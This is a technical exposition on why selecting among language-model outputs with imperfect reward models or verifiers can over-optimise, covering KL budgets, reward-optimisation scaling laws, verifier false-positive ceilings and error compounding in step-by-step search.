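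KL divergence counts every change in the output distribution, whether or not it affects quality. A model that starts writing "therefore" where it used to write "so" moves away from the base model without getting better or worse. A small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot while adding little KL. Ten nats is a meaningful amount of selection within best-of-n, but it is not a general threshold for dangerous optimisation.

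### Verifiers on mathematics problems

School mathematics avoids one weakness of these experiments, the need for a gold model to stand in for the truth, because the final number is either right or wrong. Cobbe and colleagues saw the decline beyond 400 solutions per problem, which corresponds to at most 5.0 nats, well inside the range Gao and colleagues later tested. Their 6-billion-parameter verifier had trained on only 100 solutions per problem, so it was ranking far larger sets than it had seen for any one problem.

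Another finding from the same paper helps explain the decline. Pairing a small verifier with a large solution-writing model worked better than pairing a large verifier with a small one. Cobbe and colleagues took this as a sign that the verifier may often rely on rough cues instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly. These cues are enough to rule out most bad solutions, but a large sample is likely to include a wrong solution with all the right cues.

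Letting several high-scoring solutions vote on the final answer also gave better results. Using only the top 3 to 5 as voters worked best with 100 solutions, while using about the top 30 worked best with 3,200. Relying on the single highest score became a worse choice as the sample grew, as one would expect if the very top of the ranking contained a growing share of mistakes.

The same pattern can appear on the harder MATH problems. In one small, informal test, a weak language model wrote solutions, and a classifier learned to tell which ones reached the right answer. The accuracy of the classifier's top choice often rose with n and then fell. The classifier had trained on solutions to other problems of the same kind, so over-optimisation doesn't require an unfamiliar subject. However, it doesn't always appear on mathematics, as the previous section showed.

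### How much selection a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues found that, in broad terms, training a reward model on more comparisons makes heavier selection safer. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size, and beyond that more data gave higher gold scores. Going through 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, while using 8,000 different ones improved it substantially. But α and β did not follow a clean pattern as the dataset grew, so the paper gives no rule for how much selection a given dataset allows.

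Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Their theory starts from a simplified world in which every possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. A developer has M comparisons between pairs of responses and may move at most K nats from the base model. The gain in true reward then obeys

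gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Two separate limits produce this bound, and the first comes from K. By a standard inequality, the gain from moving K nats is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. The smallest value of this expression is σ√(2K), which has the same square-root growth that Gao and colleagues saw before the curve bends.

The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of those are relevant to the prompt. The developer knows nothing about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. At best, the developer finds the best relevant response in the data. The expected maximum of m normal draws is at most σ√(2 ln m), and setting m to the number of relevant responses gives essentially the second term.

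Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can get close to this upper limit by comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses, which uses up the M comparisons and reveals the full ranking. The achievable gain then grows with the square root of ln(p√(2M)). Since the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, the upper limit is only about √2 times this gain when M is large. The same growth rate holds when the comparisons are noisy.

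For a developer, this means K should grow like ln(pM). The KL of best-of-n is roughly ln n − 1, so the number of candidates worth sampling grows at most in proportion to the number of comparisons, M, and in the construction above only with its square root. A hundred times more data would justify between 10 and 100 times as many candidates. The gain is modest, since raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases √(ln M) by only 40%.

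The budget depends heavily on p, which nobody knows. With 300,000 comparisons, the data limit overtakes the KL limit at 13.3 nats if every response in them is relevant to a given prompt, but at 6.4 nats if only one in a thousand is.

To test the theory, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A 4-billion-parameter base model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which the team paired into 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of them. Each proxy then chose among up to 8,192 responses (8.0 nats) to each of 128 new prompts, and the team recorded the highest average gold reward it reached for any number of responses.

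For the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward across ten training sizes, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. The pattern also held for the larger proxies, noisy labels, and a softer method that favors high-scoring responses without always taking the top one.

The slow growth with M seems well supported, but its exact form is less certain. A line in ln M, without the square root, explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy, and with noisy labels it fitted that proxy slightly better than the square-root form. The tests clearly favored the square root only with larger proxies and noiseless labels. The team also enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the apparent effect of more comparisons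 may therefore come from more varied prompts.

The theory also predicts that true reward levels off rather than declines. It assumes the proxy is the best possible estimate of each response's true reward given the data, and responses selected with such a proxy are, on average, at least as good as it predicts. An overly large budget would therefore be wasteful but harmless. Real declines come from proxies whose estimates are worse than the data allow, which the theory leaves out. The fits concern the height of the peak, not the n at which it occurs, so they support the budget rule only indirectly.

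### From whole answers to long chains

All the selection experiments in this section score each answer once. Step-by-step search makes a separate selection at each step. By the chain rule for KL divergence, the total divergence for a whole chain is the sum of the average divergence at each step, given the steps before it.

Suppose a search generates four candidates for each of 50 steps and keeps the highest-scoring one each time. This is an illustrative calculation, not a published measurement. Each selection can add up to ln 4 − 3/4 = 0.636 nats of KL divergence from the model's original output distribution, so the full chain can reach 50 × 0.636, or about 32 nats. That is more than three times the largest divergence that Gao and colleagues tested for best-of-n.

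The search writes 200 candidate steps, about as much text as four complete solutions. Choosing the best of four complete solutions moves the output at most 0.64 nats from the base model. To reach 32 nats that way, a system would need to choose among nearly 200 trillion complete solutions. Repeated selection is both appealing and worrying because it moves the output far from the base model while generating little text.

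Beirami and colleagues prove the general version of this bound for blockwise best-of-n, a method that splits an answer into blocks of fixed length and selects each block in turn from several candidates. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), which introduced the method, reports that it reaches similar rewards to whole-answer selection with far fewer candidates. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the bound to dialogue answers in blocks of 16 tokens. The bound was 9.4 nats with four candidates per block and 27.7 with sixteen. These answers had only about 15 blocks each, so even fairly short texts can go beyond the range covered by the best-of-n experiments.

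The true figure for a reasoning chain could be much lower than 32 nats, because many steps have one very likely continuation. Suppose the base model writes the same line 95% of the time and a single alternative the other 5%. Selecting the best of four then adds 0.05 nats if the reward model scores the usual line higher, and 0.12 if it scores the alternative higher. If 40 of the 50 steps were like this and the other ten had many possible continuations, none of them likely, the whole chain would total between 8 and 11 nats, close to the tested range. Some of that total would come from differences in wording that don't affect the answer.

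Even if the figure of 32 nats were correct, it would not show that a search had passed its peak. At 32 nats, the curve from the table gives a true reward 2.3 units below the base model's average, but there is no good reason to trust that result, because the curve describes one selection among finished answers, while a step-by-step search makes 50 mild selections using scores for different prefixes. The optimisation method matters a great deal. In reinforcement learning, some of Coste and colleagues' training runs went past 150 nats, and a small KL penalty combined with cautious use of several reward models was enough to prevent over-optimisation.

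Aouad and colleagues' bound is no easier to apply to chains of reasoning. Taken literally, it would require more than 30 trillion comparisons to support 32 nats, even if every comparison were relevant to every prompt. But the theory assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses outside the pair, whereas a process reward model that has learned to spot a wrong multiplication can do so in many different chains. Whole-answer experiments cannot settle whether its mistakes carry over just as widely, and Gao and colleagues left beam search, among other methods, for future work.

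## How the length of an answer limits whole-answer selection

Best-of-n makes one selection per problem, however long the answers are, but it can still work less well on long answers. If every step carries some risk of a mistake, the base model solves problems that need many steps less often. The system then needs more samples to find a right answer, and a larger share of the answers its verifier accepts are wrong. Both effects occur even if the verifier is equally accurate on long and short answers.

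### How many samples a long answer needs

The probability of a whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the coverage coefficient, which compares a target policy's probabilities with the base model's, also multiplies across steps. Suppose the base model takes an acceptable step 91% of the time and the target always does. Each acceptable step is then 1.1 times as likely under the target. The coefficient is 2.6 over 10 steps, 117 over 50 and about 13,800 over 100. Best-of-n needs roughly as many complete chains as the coefficient to find one acceptable answer.

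Rohatgi and colleagues distinguish this sequence-level coefficient from an action-level one, the largest factor at any single step. The sequence-level coefficient can reach 2^T even when the action-level one is no larger than 2. Sampling step by step with the exact value function takes about T times the action-level coefficient in candidate steps. In the example, that means about 110 candidate steps instead of 13,800 chains of 100 steps each. This saving is a strong reason to select steps instead of whole answers, but it depends on having the exact value function, which nobody does.

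He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, simulated a base model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time. As the chains grew longer, the accuracy of best-of-n and majority voting fell quickly, while beam search stayed much more accurate. At that success rate, it takes about 87 samples on average to get one correct 20-step chain and about 70,000 to get one correct 50-step chain.

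These examples treat every step as equally risky and every mistake as fatal, but the coefficient depends on the overall chance of success. If the target is the base model's right answers in their original proportions, and the base model is right with probability p, then C = 1/p however many steps there are. A chain of 500 steps that succeeds half the time has a coefficient of 2. The coefficient also depends on what counts as success. If only a single best answer counts, word for word, as He and colleagues assume, the coefficient for any long text is far larger than it would be if all right answers counted.

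Longer answers tend to be less successful. *Give Up to Get More* (2026), a paper on dividing a sampling budget among problems, reports that problems with lower success rates produced longer outputs, and that right answers were shorter than wrong ones in every workload. This doesn't show that length causes failure, since a hard problem may both require more steps and make each step more likely to go wrong.

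### Why more samples require a better reward model

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse what happens when a system draws those extra samples and an imperfect reward model chooses among them. They describe the reward model by ε², its mean squared error over the base model's answers. Their coefficient C averages the ratio of target to base probability over the target's answers, instead of taking the largest ratio. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of the target's true reward by at most about

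C/n + √(n · ε²)

provided n is somewhat larger than C.

The first term covers the risk that the sample contains no answer as good as the target's, and it shrinks as n grows. The second covers scoring errors. Best-of-n returns any given answer at most n times as often as the base model writes it, so the mean squared error over the answers it returns is at most n · ε². The average size of the error is therefore at most √n · ε.

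The second term does not depend on T, so for the same n and ε², a single selection among long answers is no more error-prone than one among short answers. But C can grow exponentially with T, and a larger C requires a larger n, which increases the second term. The best compromise is n of order (C/ε)^(2/3), which limits the loss to about (C · ε²)^(1/3).

If a reward model has ε² = 0.0001, its scores are typically off by about 0.01. With C = 4, as in the cookie problem, the best n is around 50 and the loss is at most about 0.07. With C = 13,800, the best n is in the tens of thousands and the upper limit on the loss exceeds 1. The loss can never be more than 1 anyway, so the guarantee is useless, even though the reward model's average error is the same.

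A better algorithm cannot remove this problem. Huang and colleagues prove that when C is at least 16, any algorithm that samples answers and receives their scores has a loss of at least ¼√(C · ε²) in some case. This happens because ε² averages over the base model's typical answers, while the target relies on rare ones.

Suppose the base model is right with probability p, and a useless reward model scores every answer 0. Its error is 1 on right answers and 0 on wrong ones, so its mean squared error ε² equals p. Since C = 1/p, the product C · ε² is 1 for any p. At C = 13,800, this useless model has a mean squared error of only about 0.00007. For long problems, a reward model's error therefore means little until one compares it with the base model's success rate.

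The cube root in the upper limit gives a larger loss than the square root in the lower one. If C · ε² is 0.001, the losses are about 0.1 and 0.03 (again without constants). Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can do this much worse than the best possible method, even with the ideal n, and they propose a more cautious algorithm that closes the gap.

For right-or-wrong problems, however, best-of-n is close to the best possible. The relevant target raises the probability of every right answer by the same factor, 1/p, so the average ratio and the largest ratio are equal. Huang and colleagues show that when the largest ratio is C, choosing n near C · ln(1/ε) limits the loss to about √(C · ε²), the lower limit, apart from a logarithmic factor. Best-of-n could still do worse than other methods on tasks graded more finely than right or wrong, such as proofs judged in full instead of by their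 final number.

The same work includes tests with up to 20,000 answers per problem. With Phi-3-Mini as the base model and n = 8,192, selecting with the smallest of four reward models (1.4 billion parameters) lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6% relative to the base model. The other three raised it by 4% to 13%. On the harder MATH problems, those three raised accuracy by 15% to 42%, and the smallest made no clear difference. Selection helped more on the harder problems, probably because the base model had more room to improve. The results support the formula's dependence on n and ε², but the tests did not vary answer length, so its dependence on length remains untested.

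### A more favorable result for best-of-n

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that Huang and colleagues' negative result depends on how success is measured. Outside right-or-wrong tasks, developers know which of two answers people prefer, but rarely know an answer's true reward as a number. Sriraman and Block therefore measure a method by its win rate, the share of comparisons in which its answer beats one from the base model, with ties counting half.

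They also replace squared error, because multiplying every score by 10 changes the squared error but not which answer is selected. Their alternative, written δ here, is the average disagreement between the reward model and the true reward over pairs of the base model's answers. A reversed preference counts as 1, and a tie in only one of the two rankings counts as ½.

Leaving out constants and logarithms again, they prove that best-of-n loses at most about

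n · δ + E(n)

in win rate, where E(n) is the part of the target's probability that exceeds n times the base model's. They also prove that no method using only samples and scores can guarantee a loss much below the smallest value of this expression. With a well-chosen n, best-of-n is therefore optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The earlier negative result fails to carry over because it relies on a few rare answers with very high rewards. Missing those answers costs a lot of average reward but hardly changes the win rate.

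This means that best-of-n does not use its samples badly, at least for dialogue, writing and similar tasks, but long answers still need just as many samples. For a target consisting of the base model's right answers, E(n) is 1 − n/C until n reaches C, and zero after that. With C = 13,800 and n = 1,000, E(n) is 0.93, so nearly all of the target is still out of reach. Sriraman and Block separately prove that, in the worst case, about C samples are needed even with a perfect reward model.

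Over-optimisation also remains, because the scoring term, n · δ, grows with n. The proposed fix is to return a random answer from the top 1/M of the scores, with M fixed, instead of the highest-scoring one. The scoring term then becomes M · δ, which doesn't grow with n. But M also replaces n in the other term, so M still has to be about as large as C.

The new result changes little for mathematics. If answers are either right or wrong, the win rate equals (1 − p + accuracy)/2, so any loss of accuracy lowers the win rate by half as much. The theorem also requires a reward model that gives only two scores. With finer scores, the reward model ranks some wrong answers above others even though they are tied, and each such pair adds ½ to the disagreement. On a long problem where nearly all answers are wrong, δ would be close to ½ even for a reward model that always ranks right answers above wrong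 ones.

### The ceiling set by false positives

The second way that length does harm is easiest to see with a verifier that only accepts or rejects. The system samples answers and returns one that the verifier accepts. Let p be the chance that an answer is right, τ the chance that the verifier accepts a right answer, and f its false-positive rate. An answer is both right and accepted with probability τp, and both wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p). The accuracy among accepted answers is therefore

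τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

Drawing more samples makes the verifier more likely to accept at least one, but does not change this ratio. Accuracy cannot exceed the ratio, however much computation is used.

Now suppose every step succeeds with probability 0.98, so p = 0.98^T, and the verifier stays at τ = 0.9 and f = 0.05.

| Steps | Base model's accuracy | Samples for a 95% chance of a right answer | Ceiling on accuracy |
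|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 2 | 99% |
| 50 | 36% | 7 | 91% |
| 100 | 13% | 22 | 73% |
| 200 | 1.8% | 169 | 24% |
| 400 | 0.03% | about 9,700 | 0.6% |

For answers of 200 steps, the budget allows 169 samples. A perfect verifier would find the right answer among them, but this one accepts about three wrong answers for every right one.

Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by τ/f, which is 18 here, regardless of the answer's length. At 50 steps, the odds are 0.57 to 1 before checking and about 10 to 1 after acceptance. At 200 steps, they are 0.018 to 1 before checking and only 0.32 to 1 after acceptance. Reaching 90% accuracy at 200 steps would require a factor of about 500. With τ unchanged, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.18%.

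The weak point of this calculation is that it holds f fixed. An answer with more steps gives a verifier more chances to notice an error, which could lower f, but also more material to check, which could raise it. Which effect is larger probably depends on the verifier.

*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same ceiling in a more general setting that limits how far selection may move from the base model. Once that limit is loose enough, the loss no longer depends on it and equals (1 − p)(1 − pJ/s), where J = τ − f is a standard measure of a test's quality and s is the share of answers that the verifier accepts. In the example, the loss at 200 steps is 76 points even though J is as high as 0.85.

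Some verifiers, such as proof checkers, have no false positives, so f = 0 and the ceiling is 100% at any length. If a proof checker rejects half of the valid proofs, for instance because it runs out of time, the system needs twice as many samples but loses no accuracy. Length then affects only the number of samples needed.

### Unit tests as an early example

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) demonstrated the ceiling on short programming tasks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They sampled at least 200 programs per task from models such as Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o. They used the ordinary unit tests of HumanEval, a set of Python problems, as the verifier, and a much larger set of hidden tests to check which programs were correct.

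A larger share of the weaker models' passing programs were wrong. For several of these models, passing programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's single attempts, so even unlimited sampling could not have raised their accuracy to GPT-4o's level.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if a wrong program that passes the tests does damage. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one that passed lost up to 8 points, and finding no passing program earned nothing. The best number of attempts was often below 10 even with no penalty for computation, and for some weak models it was zero. Easy tasks tend to yield a passing program early, so the tasks that still need a tenth attempt are mostly hard ones, where a passing program is less likely to be correct.

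The models in that study are long out of date, but the formula applies to any model. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, repeated part of the analysis and found that wrong programs were much more likely to pass when a strong model had written them, which at first looks like the reverse of the earlier result. The false-positive rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, presumably because a strong model's mistakes are subtler.

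The two findings fit together, because a weak model writes so many more wrong programs. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time with f = 1.5%, a strong one is right 85% of the time with f = 31%, and all correct programs pass. Accuracy among passing programs is then 88% for the weak model and 95% for the strong one. (The success rates are invented for illustration.)

At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter model more often than wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter model. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each base model so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often, about what chance would give. A developer who changes the base model therefore has to measure the verifier's error rates again.

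### What the ceiling looks like at small budgets

Iyengar also derives how accuracy approaches the ceiling. If the system draws n answers, returns a random one of those the verifier accepts, and fails if there are none, its success rate on a given problem is

(τp/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ), where s = τp + f(1 − p)

The first factor is the ceiling and the second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer. As n grows, this procedure stops improving but never gets worse, unlike best-of-n with a flawed score, which can get worse.

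At 200 steps in the example, success is 5.7% with 4 samples, 12% with 10 and 24% with 100, although pass@100 is 83%. The verifier's false positives hardly matter when there are few samples. Lowering the false-positive rate f from 5% to 0.18% would raise success with 4 samples from 5.7% to 6.2%, a difference that most experiments would miss. With 100 samples, it would raise success from 24% to 75%.

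A similar gap appears in real data, although with majority voting instead of a verifier. On 128 MATH problems with up to 10,000 answers each from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pass@k reached 98%, but majority-voting accuracy stayed near 43%.

Averages over problems can also mislead, so the formula has to use each problem's own success rate. This model solved a MATH problem 27% of the time on average, which would give a pass@10 of 96% if all problems were equally hard. The actual pass@10 was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

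### Asking the verifier again

One remedy is to check each answer several times and accept it only if it passes most of the checks. If the checks' errors were independent, using three checks would lower the example's false-positive rate from 5% to 0.7%, raise its true-positive rate from 90% to 97%, and raise the ceiling at 200 steps from 24% to 71%.

But a verifier that accepts a wrong answer once is likely to accept it again. Suppose that one wrong answer in 12 is convincing enough to pass 60% of checks, while the others never pass. The average false-positive rate is again 5%. With many checks, however, nearly all the convincing answers pass most of them, so under majority voting the false-positive rate rises to 8.3%. Even if every right answer now passes, the ceiling at 200 steps falls from 24% to 18%.

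Iyengar proves that extra checks lower the ceiling if and only if they increase the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. In the example above, the factors are 1.67 for wrong answers and 1.11 for right ones. If every answer either always passes or never does, extra checks change nothing.

To see which case applies in practice, Iyengar used the recorded verdicts of eight language models acting as judges. Each check used one judge picked at random. On MATH-500, moving from one check to nine raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4% and the share of right answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%. A third of the wrong answers had been accepted by at least six of the eight judges. The eight extra checks per answer changed final accuracy by only −0.3 to +0.1 points.

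On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change made the judges accept wrong answers a quarter less often and right answers 7% more often. Accuracy improved by 1.2 points with 4 samples and by 4.8 points with 64. The judges' mistakes were more varied on GPQA, so a majority could outvote a judge that was wrong. Using different judges therefore does not guarantee independent errors, and developers have to test whether the judges' mistakes coincide on their task.

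### Stricter thresholds

A developer can also raise the ceiling by requiring a higher reward-model score before accepting an answer. A stricter threshold lowers both τ and f. Plotting τ against f for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a given problem, this curve and the base model's accuracy p completely determine the accuracy of both best-of-n and rejection sampling, which draws answers until one passes the threshold.

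As the threshold rises, f approaches zero and the ratio τ/f approaches the slope of the curve at its starting point, where almost nothing passes. If that slope is α, accuracy approaches

αp / (αp + 1 − p)

This limit is the earlier ceiling with α in place of τ/f, and best-of-n approaches it as n grows. If some right answers score higher than every wrong one, the limit is 100%. For the chains in the table, 90% accuracy requires a slope of about 16 at 50 steps and about 500 at 200 steps, so a score that is good enough for short problems can be far too weak for long ones.

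With few samples, accuracy depends on the opposite end of the curve, where the threshold rejects only the worst answers. A reward model can be good at one end and poor at the other. Dorner and colleagues prove that results up to any given budget are compatible with a final accuracy of either 0% or 100%. If the ROC curve is concave, meaning that stricter thresholds never make τ/f worse, the final accuracy can be anything from what the system has already reached to 100%. In their tests on GSM8K, two verifiers that performed alike with few samples performed differently when the system drew more.

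Iyengar's comparison of scores and judges shows how much the top of the curve can vary between tasks. On MATH-500, choosing the answer that Weaver, a system that combines many weak verifiers, scored highest gave 86% to 93% accuracy, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA, it gave only about 43%, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge's verdict.

Rejection sampling reaches a given accuracy with fewer samples on average than best-of-n, because it stops as soon as an answer passes. But the threshold is hard to choose in practice. For 200-step chains, the developer needs to know whether the verifier's false-positive rate is below 0.18%. Establishing this with 95% confidence would require testing the verifier on about 1,700 wrong answers, even if it rejected all of them.

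Step-by-step search can avoid much of the sampling, but not necessarily the loss from a faulty final choice. He and colleagues study a beam search that ranks prefixes by the base model's own probabilities and uses a reward model only to choose among the finished answers. Their guarantee includes a term of order √(C · ε²), where C is the coefficient for the whole chain, and they construct cases in which the loss is that large.

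## How errors can multiply when every step is selected

Selecting steps instead of whole answers can greatly reduce the sampling needed for long problems. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a method that has rewards only for finished answers cannot avoid the extra sampling. But a step-by-step search depends on its reward model at every step instead of once, and a wrong choice at one step affects all the later ones.

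### The survival calculation

If a search keeps one prefix at a time and each selection has a 98% chance of staying on a correct path, the chance of still being on one after T selections is 0.98^T, which is about 2% after 200 selections.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, that there is only one right path, and that the search can never return to it after leaving. The table shows how survival changes when the first two assumptions fail.

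| Risk of losing the right path | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% at every step | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| None on half the problems, 4% per step on the rest | 83% | 56% | 50% |
| Rising steadily from 2% at step 1 to 6% at step 200 | 81% | 28% | 0.03% |
| Two right prefixes, each with a 2% risk, lost independently | 99.6% | 98% | 92% |
| Two right prefixes, where losing one means a 50% chance of losing the other | 90% | 61% | 13% |

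Reward models make more errors on some problems than on others, so errors tend to cluster. In the second row, the average risk is still 2% per step, but survival levels off at 50% because the easy half of the problems never fail. For a given average risk, differences in risk between problems always raise average survival. Compounding an average error rate over a long chain therefore overstates the loss.

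The risk can also rise along the chain, as in the third row, if selection makes the prefixes less and less like the reward model's training data. A 98% success rate measured on the base model's own prefixes may not hold for the prefixes a search produces.

Most problems have more than one correct path, and beam search keeps several prefixes. If there are two correct prefixes at every step and the reward model discards them independently, the risk of losing both is only 0.04% per step. But the prefixes in a beam often share most of their text, so a reward model that scores one too low will probably score the other too low for the same reason. In the last row of the table, this overlap removes most of the benefit of having two correct prefixes.

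A correct chain can also fail because every candidate for the next step is wrong. If the base model writes a correct step 80% of the time, four candidates are all wrong 0.16% of the time, so 27% of 200-step chains would fail even with a perfect reward model. Eight candidates would reduce that failure rate to 0.05%. However, with an imperfect reward model, more candidates also make it more likely that at least one is a wrong step that the model overrates, as in best-of-n.

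The assumption that the search cannot go back matters most. *Learning to Search via Retrospective Imitation* (2018) models a search that can go back as a walk along a line, in which a right decision moves one step towards the goal and a wrong one moves one step away. If the error rate ε is below one half, errors make this search longer but not less accurate, and reaching a goal N steps away takes N/(1 − 2ε) decisions on average. A goal 200 steps away takes about 208 decisions at an error rate of 2% and 1,000 at 40%.

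The walk assumes that the search can undo a mistake as easily as it made it, which requires noticing the mistake early. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) studies models that write out an attempt, look for errors and try again. It proves that this method has no advantage over independent attempts if the model can locate errors only in the second half of a chain. Such a model can rule out the continuations of a wrong first step only one at a time, and there are too many of them. With two options at each step, a 40-step chain can get from a wrong first step to its halfway point in about 500,000 ways.

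### Imitation learning and game trees

The curse of horizon was studied long before language models. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, examined it in systems that learn to copy an expert, for example at driving in a racing game. After one mistake, such a system may be in a situation the expert never encountered.

If the system errs with probability ε per step in familiar situations, the expected number of mistakes over T steps can grow in proportion to T²ε instead of Tε. For example, if the error rate is 0.1% and every step after the first mistake is also wrong, the average number of wrong steps is 4.9 out of 100 and 18.8 out of 200. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps. If mistakes were independent, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

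This quadratic growth applies to tasks like driving, where every bad step adds to the total loss. An answer that is either right or wrong can't get worse after its first fatal error, so its chance of failure is at most Tε, as long as ε is the error rate on prefixes that are still right. In the example, 18% of 200-step chains would fail, whatever happened after the first mistake.

Ross and Bagnell's solution was to train the system over several rounds as it gradually takes over from the expert, so that it learns from situations it caused. The equivalent for a reward model would be to train it on prefixes that a search selected.

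Thirty years earlier, Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, found that searching deeper can make a game-playing program choose worse moves. Such programs commonly use minimax search, which looks a fixed number of moves ahead, scores the resulting positions with an imperfect evaluation function, and works backwards on the assumption that each player picks the best option. Nau proved that for an infinite class of game trees with independent, identically distributed evaluation errors, deeper search brings the program's choices closer to random unless it reaches the end of the game.

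In the simplest of these trees, every decision that matters is between one winning move and one losing move. If the evaluation function misjudges 1% of positions, working back through six levels raises the error rate to about 7%. Errors grow because a lost position looks won if the program misjudges either of its two continuations. In a deep enough search, all the moves usually get the same value, so the program has to pick one at random.

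Nau noted that chess and checkers did not seem to have this problem. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) later showed that modeling the evaluation errors more suitably, with real-valued scores, is enough to make it disappear. Wilson, Parker and Nau argue in *Error Minimizing Minimax* that even games without the problem overall probably have it in some parts.

Reasoning chains have no opponent, so route-finding is a closer comparison than minimax. *Thinking Too Much*, a large study of route-finding on maps from commercial computer games, found that looking further ahead quite often led to worse moves. Deeper search therefore does make decisions worse in some searches. But the history of minimax is also a reason to be cautious about the survival calculation, because a model with independent errors predicted a collapse that never happened in chess programs.

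### Combining step scores

The beam search in *VersaPRM* (2025) combines step scores in every round, so the choice of product, minimum or last step affects each selection as well as the final answer. The three rules can disagree badly:

| Chain | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 200 steps, all scored 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Right, 50 steps scored 0.99 except one false alarm at 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
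| Wrong, 10 steps scored 0.99 except the wrong one at 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

Multiplying the step scores ranks the wrong chain first because it is short. Using the minimum score correctly ranks the 200-step chain first, but a single low score on a correct step can push a right chain below a wrong one. Using only the last step's score doesn't distinguish between the three chains, because the reward model's low scores on earlier steps did not lower its score for the last one.

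The right rule for combining step scores depends on what the scores mean. Multiplying them gives the probability that the whole chain is right if each score is the probability that a step is right given that all earlier steps are right. But if each score is the probability that the whole prefix is free of errors, multiplying counts the same doubt many times. For example, a 50-step chain might score 1 for each of the first two prefixes and 0.9 for each of the other 48 because the third step is doubtful. The chain has a 90% chance of being right, but the product of its scores is about 0.006.

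Jia and colleagues point out that the last prefix contains every earlier step, so it is enough to determine whether the whole chain is right. This favours using the last score if the reward model judges prefixes accurately. It also causes a problem in training. When they trained a model on final-answer labels, with its worst prefix score as the chain's score, the model soon gave meaningful scores only at the last prefix. Such a model can rank finished answers but is useless for choosing steps.

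Scoring a chain by its lowest step score has a weakness similar to the winner's curse, because the lowest of many scores is usually too low by accident. This makes longer chains look worse even when every step is equally good. If a reward model gives correct steps an average score of 0.9, with independent normal errors of standard deviation 0.05, the lowest score in a correct chain averages 0.82 for 10 steps, 0.79 for 50 and 0.76 for 200.

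If a reward model wrongly flags 1% of correct steps, with independent errors, a rule that rejects any chain with a flagged step would reject about 10% of correct chains with 10 steps, 39% of those with 50 and 87% of those with 200.

However, wrong chains set off the same false alarms, so among chains of equal length, a right one is always about five times as likely to pass as one with a single wrong step. In that case, the system has to draw more samples because of false alarms, but the accepted answers are no less accurate. When lengths differ, false alarms favor shorter chains. A 10-step chain with one wrong step passes 18% of the time, while a right chain of 200 steps passes only 13%.

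Beam search normally compares prefixes with the same number of steps, which avoids this bias until some chains finish before others. The bias then affects the choice among finished solutions of different lengths.

### A small bias at every step

The survival calculation assumes that any single error ruins the whole chain. In Rohatgi and colleagues' example, every string of a's and b's is acceptable, so no single choice is wrong. But overvaluing the letter a by 10% makes the system write it 52.4% of the time instead of 50%.

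The average surplus of a's grows in proportion to the length of the string, but the random variation in their number grows only with the square root of the length. The last column gives the total variation distance between the system's output and the target, which is at most 1.

| Letters | Average surplus of a's | Standard deviation | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4 | 5 | 0.19 |
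| 1,000 | 24 | 16 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 238 | 50 | 0.98 |

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for a bias of size ε, the distance grows at least in proportion to ε√T until it gets close to 1. To keep the distance at about 0.2 when T rises from 100 letters to 10,000, a developer would have to reduce the bias from 10% to 1%. They also prove that whenever every estimate is within a factor κ of the true value, the distance is at most T√(2 ln κ). For errors of 10%, this limit exceeds 1 from three letters on, so it guarantees nothing at these lengths.

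Every string the system writes still earns the full reward, so the bias reduces only the variety of its output. About half of all acceptable strings contain no more a's than b's. At 10,000 letters, the biased system is less than 1/80,000 as likely as it should be to write any given one of these strings, so running it again is very unlikely to produce them.

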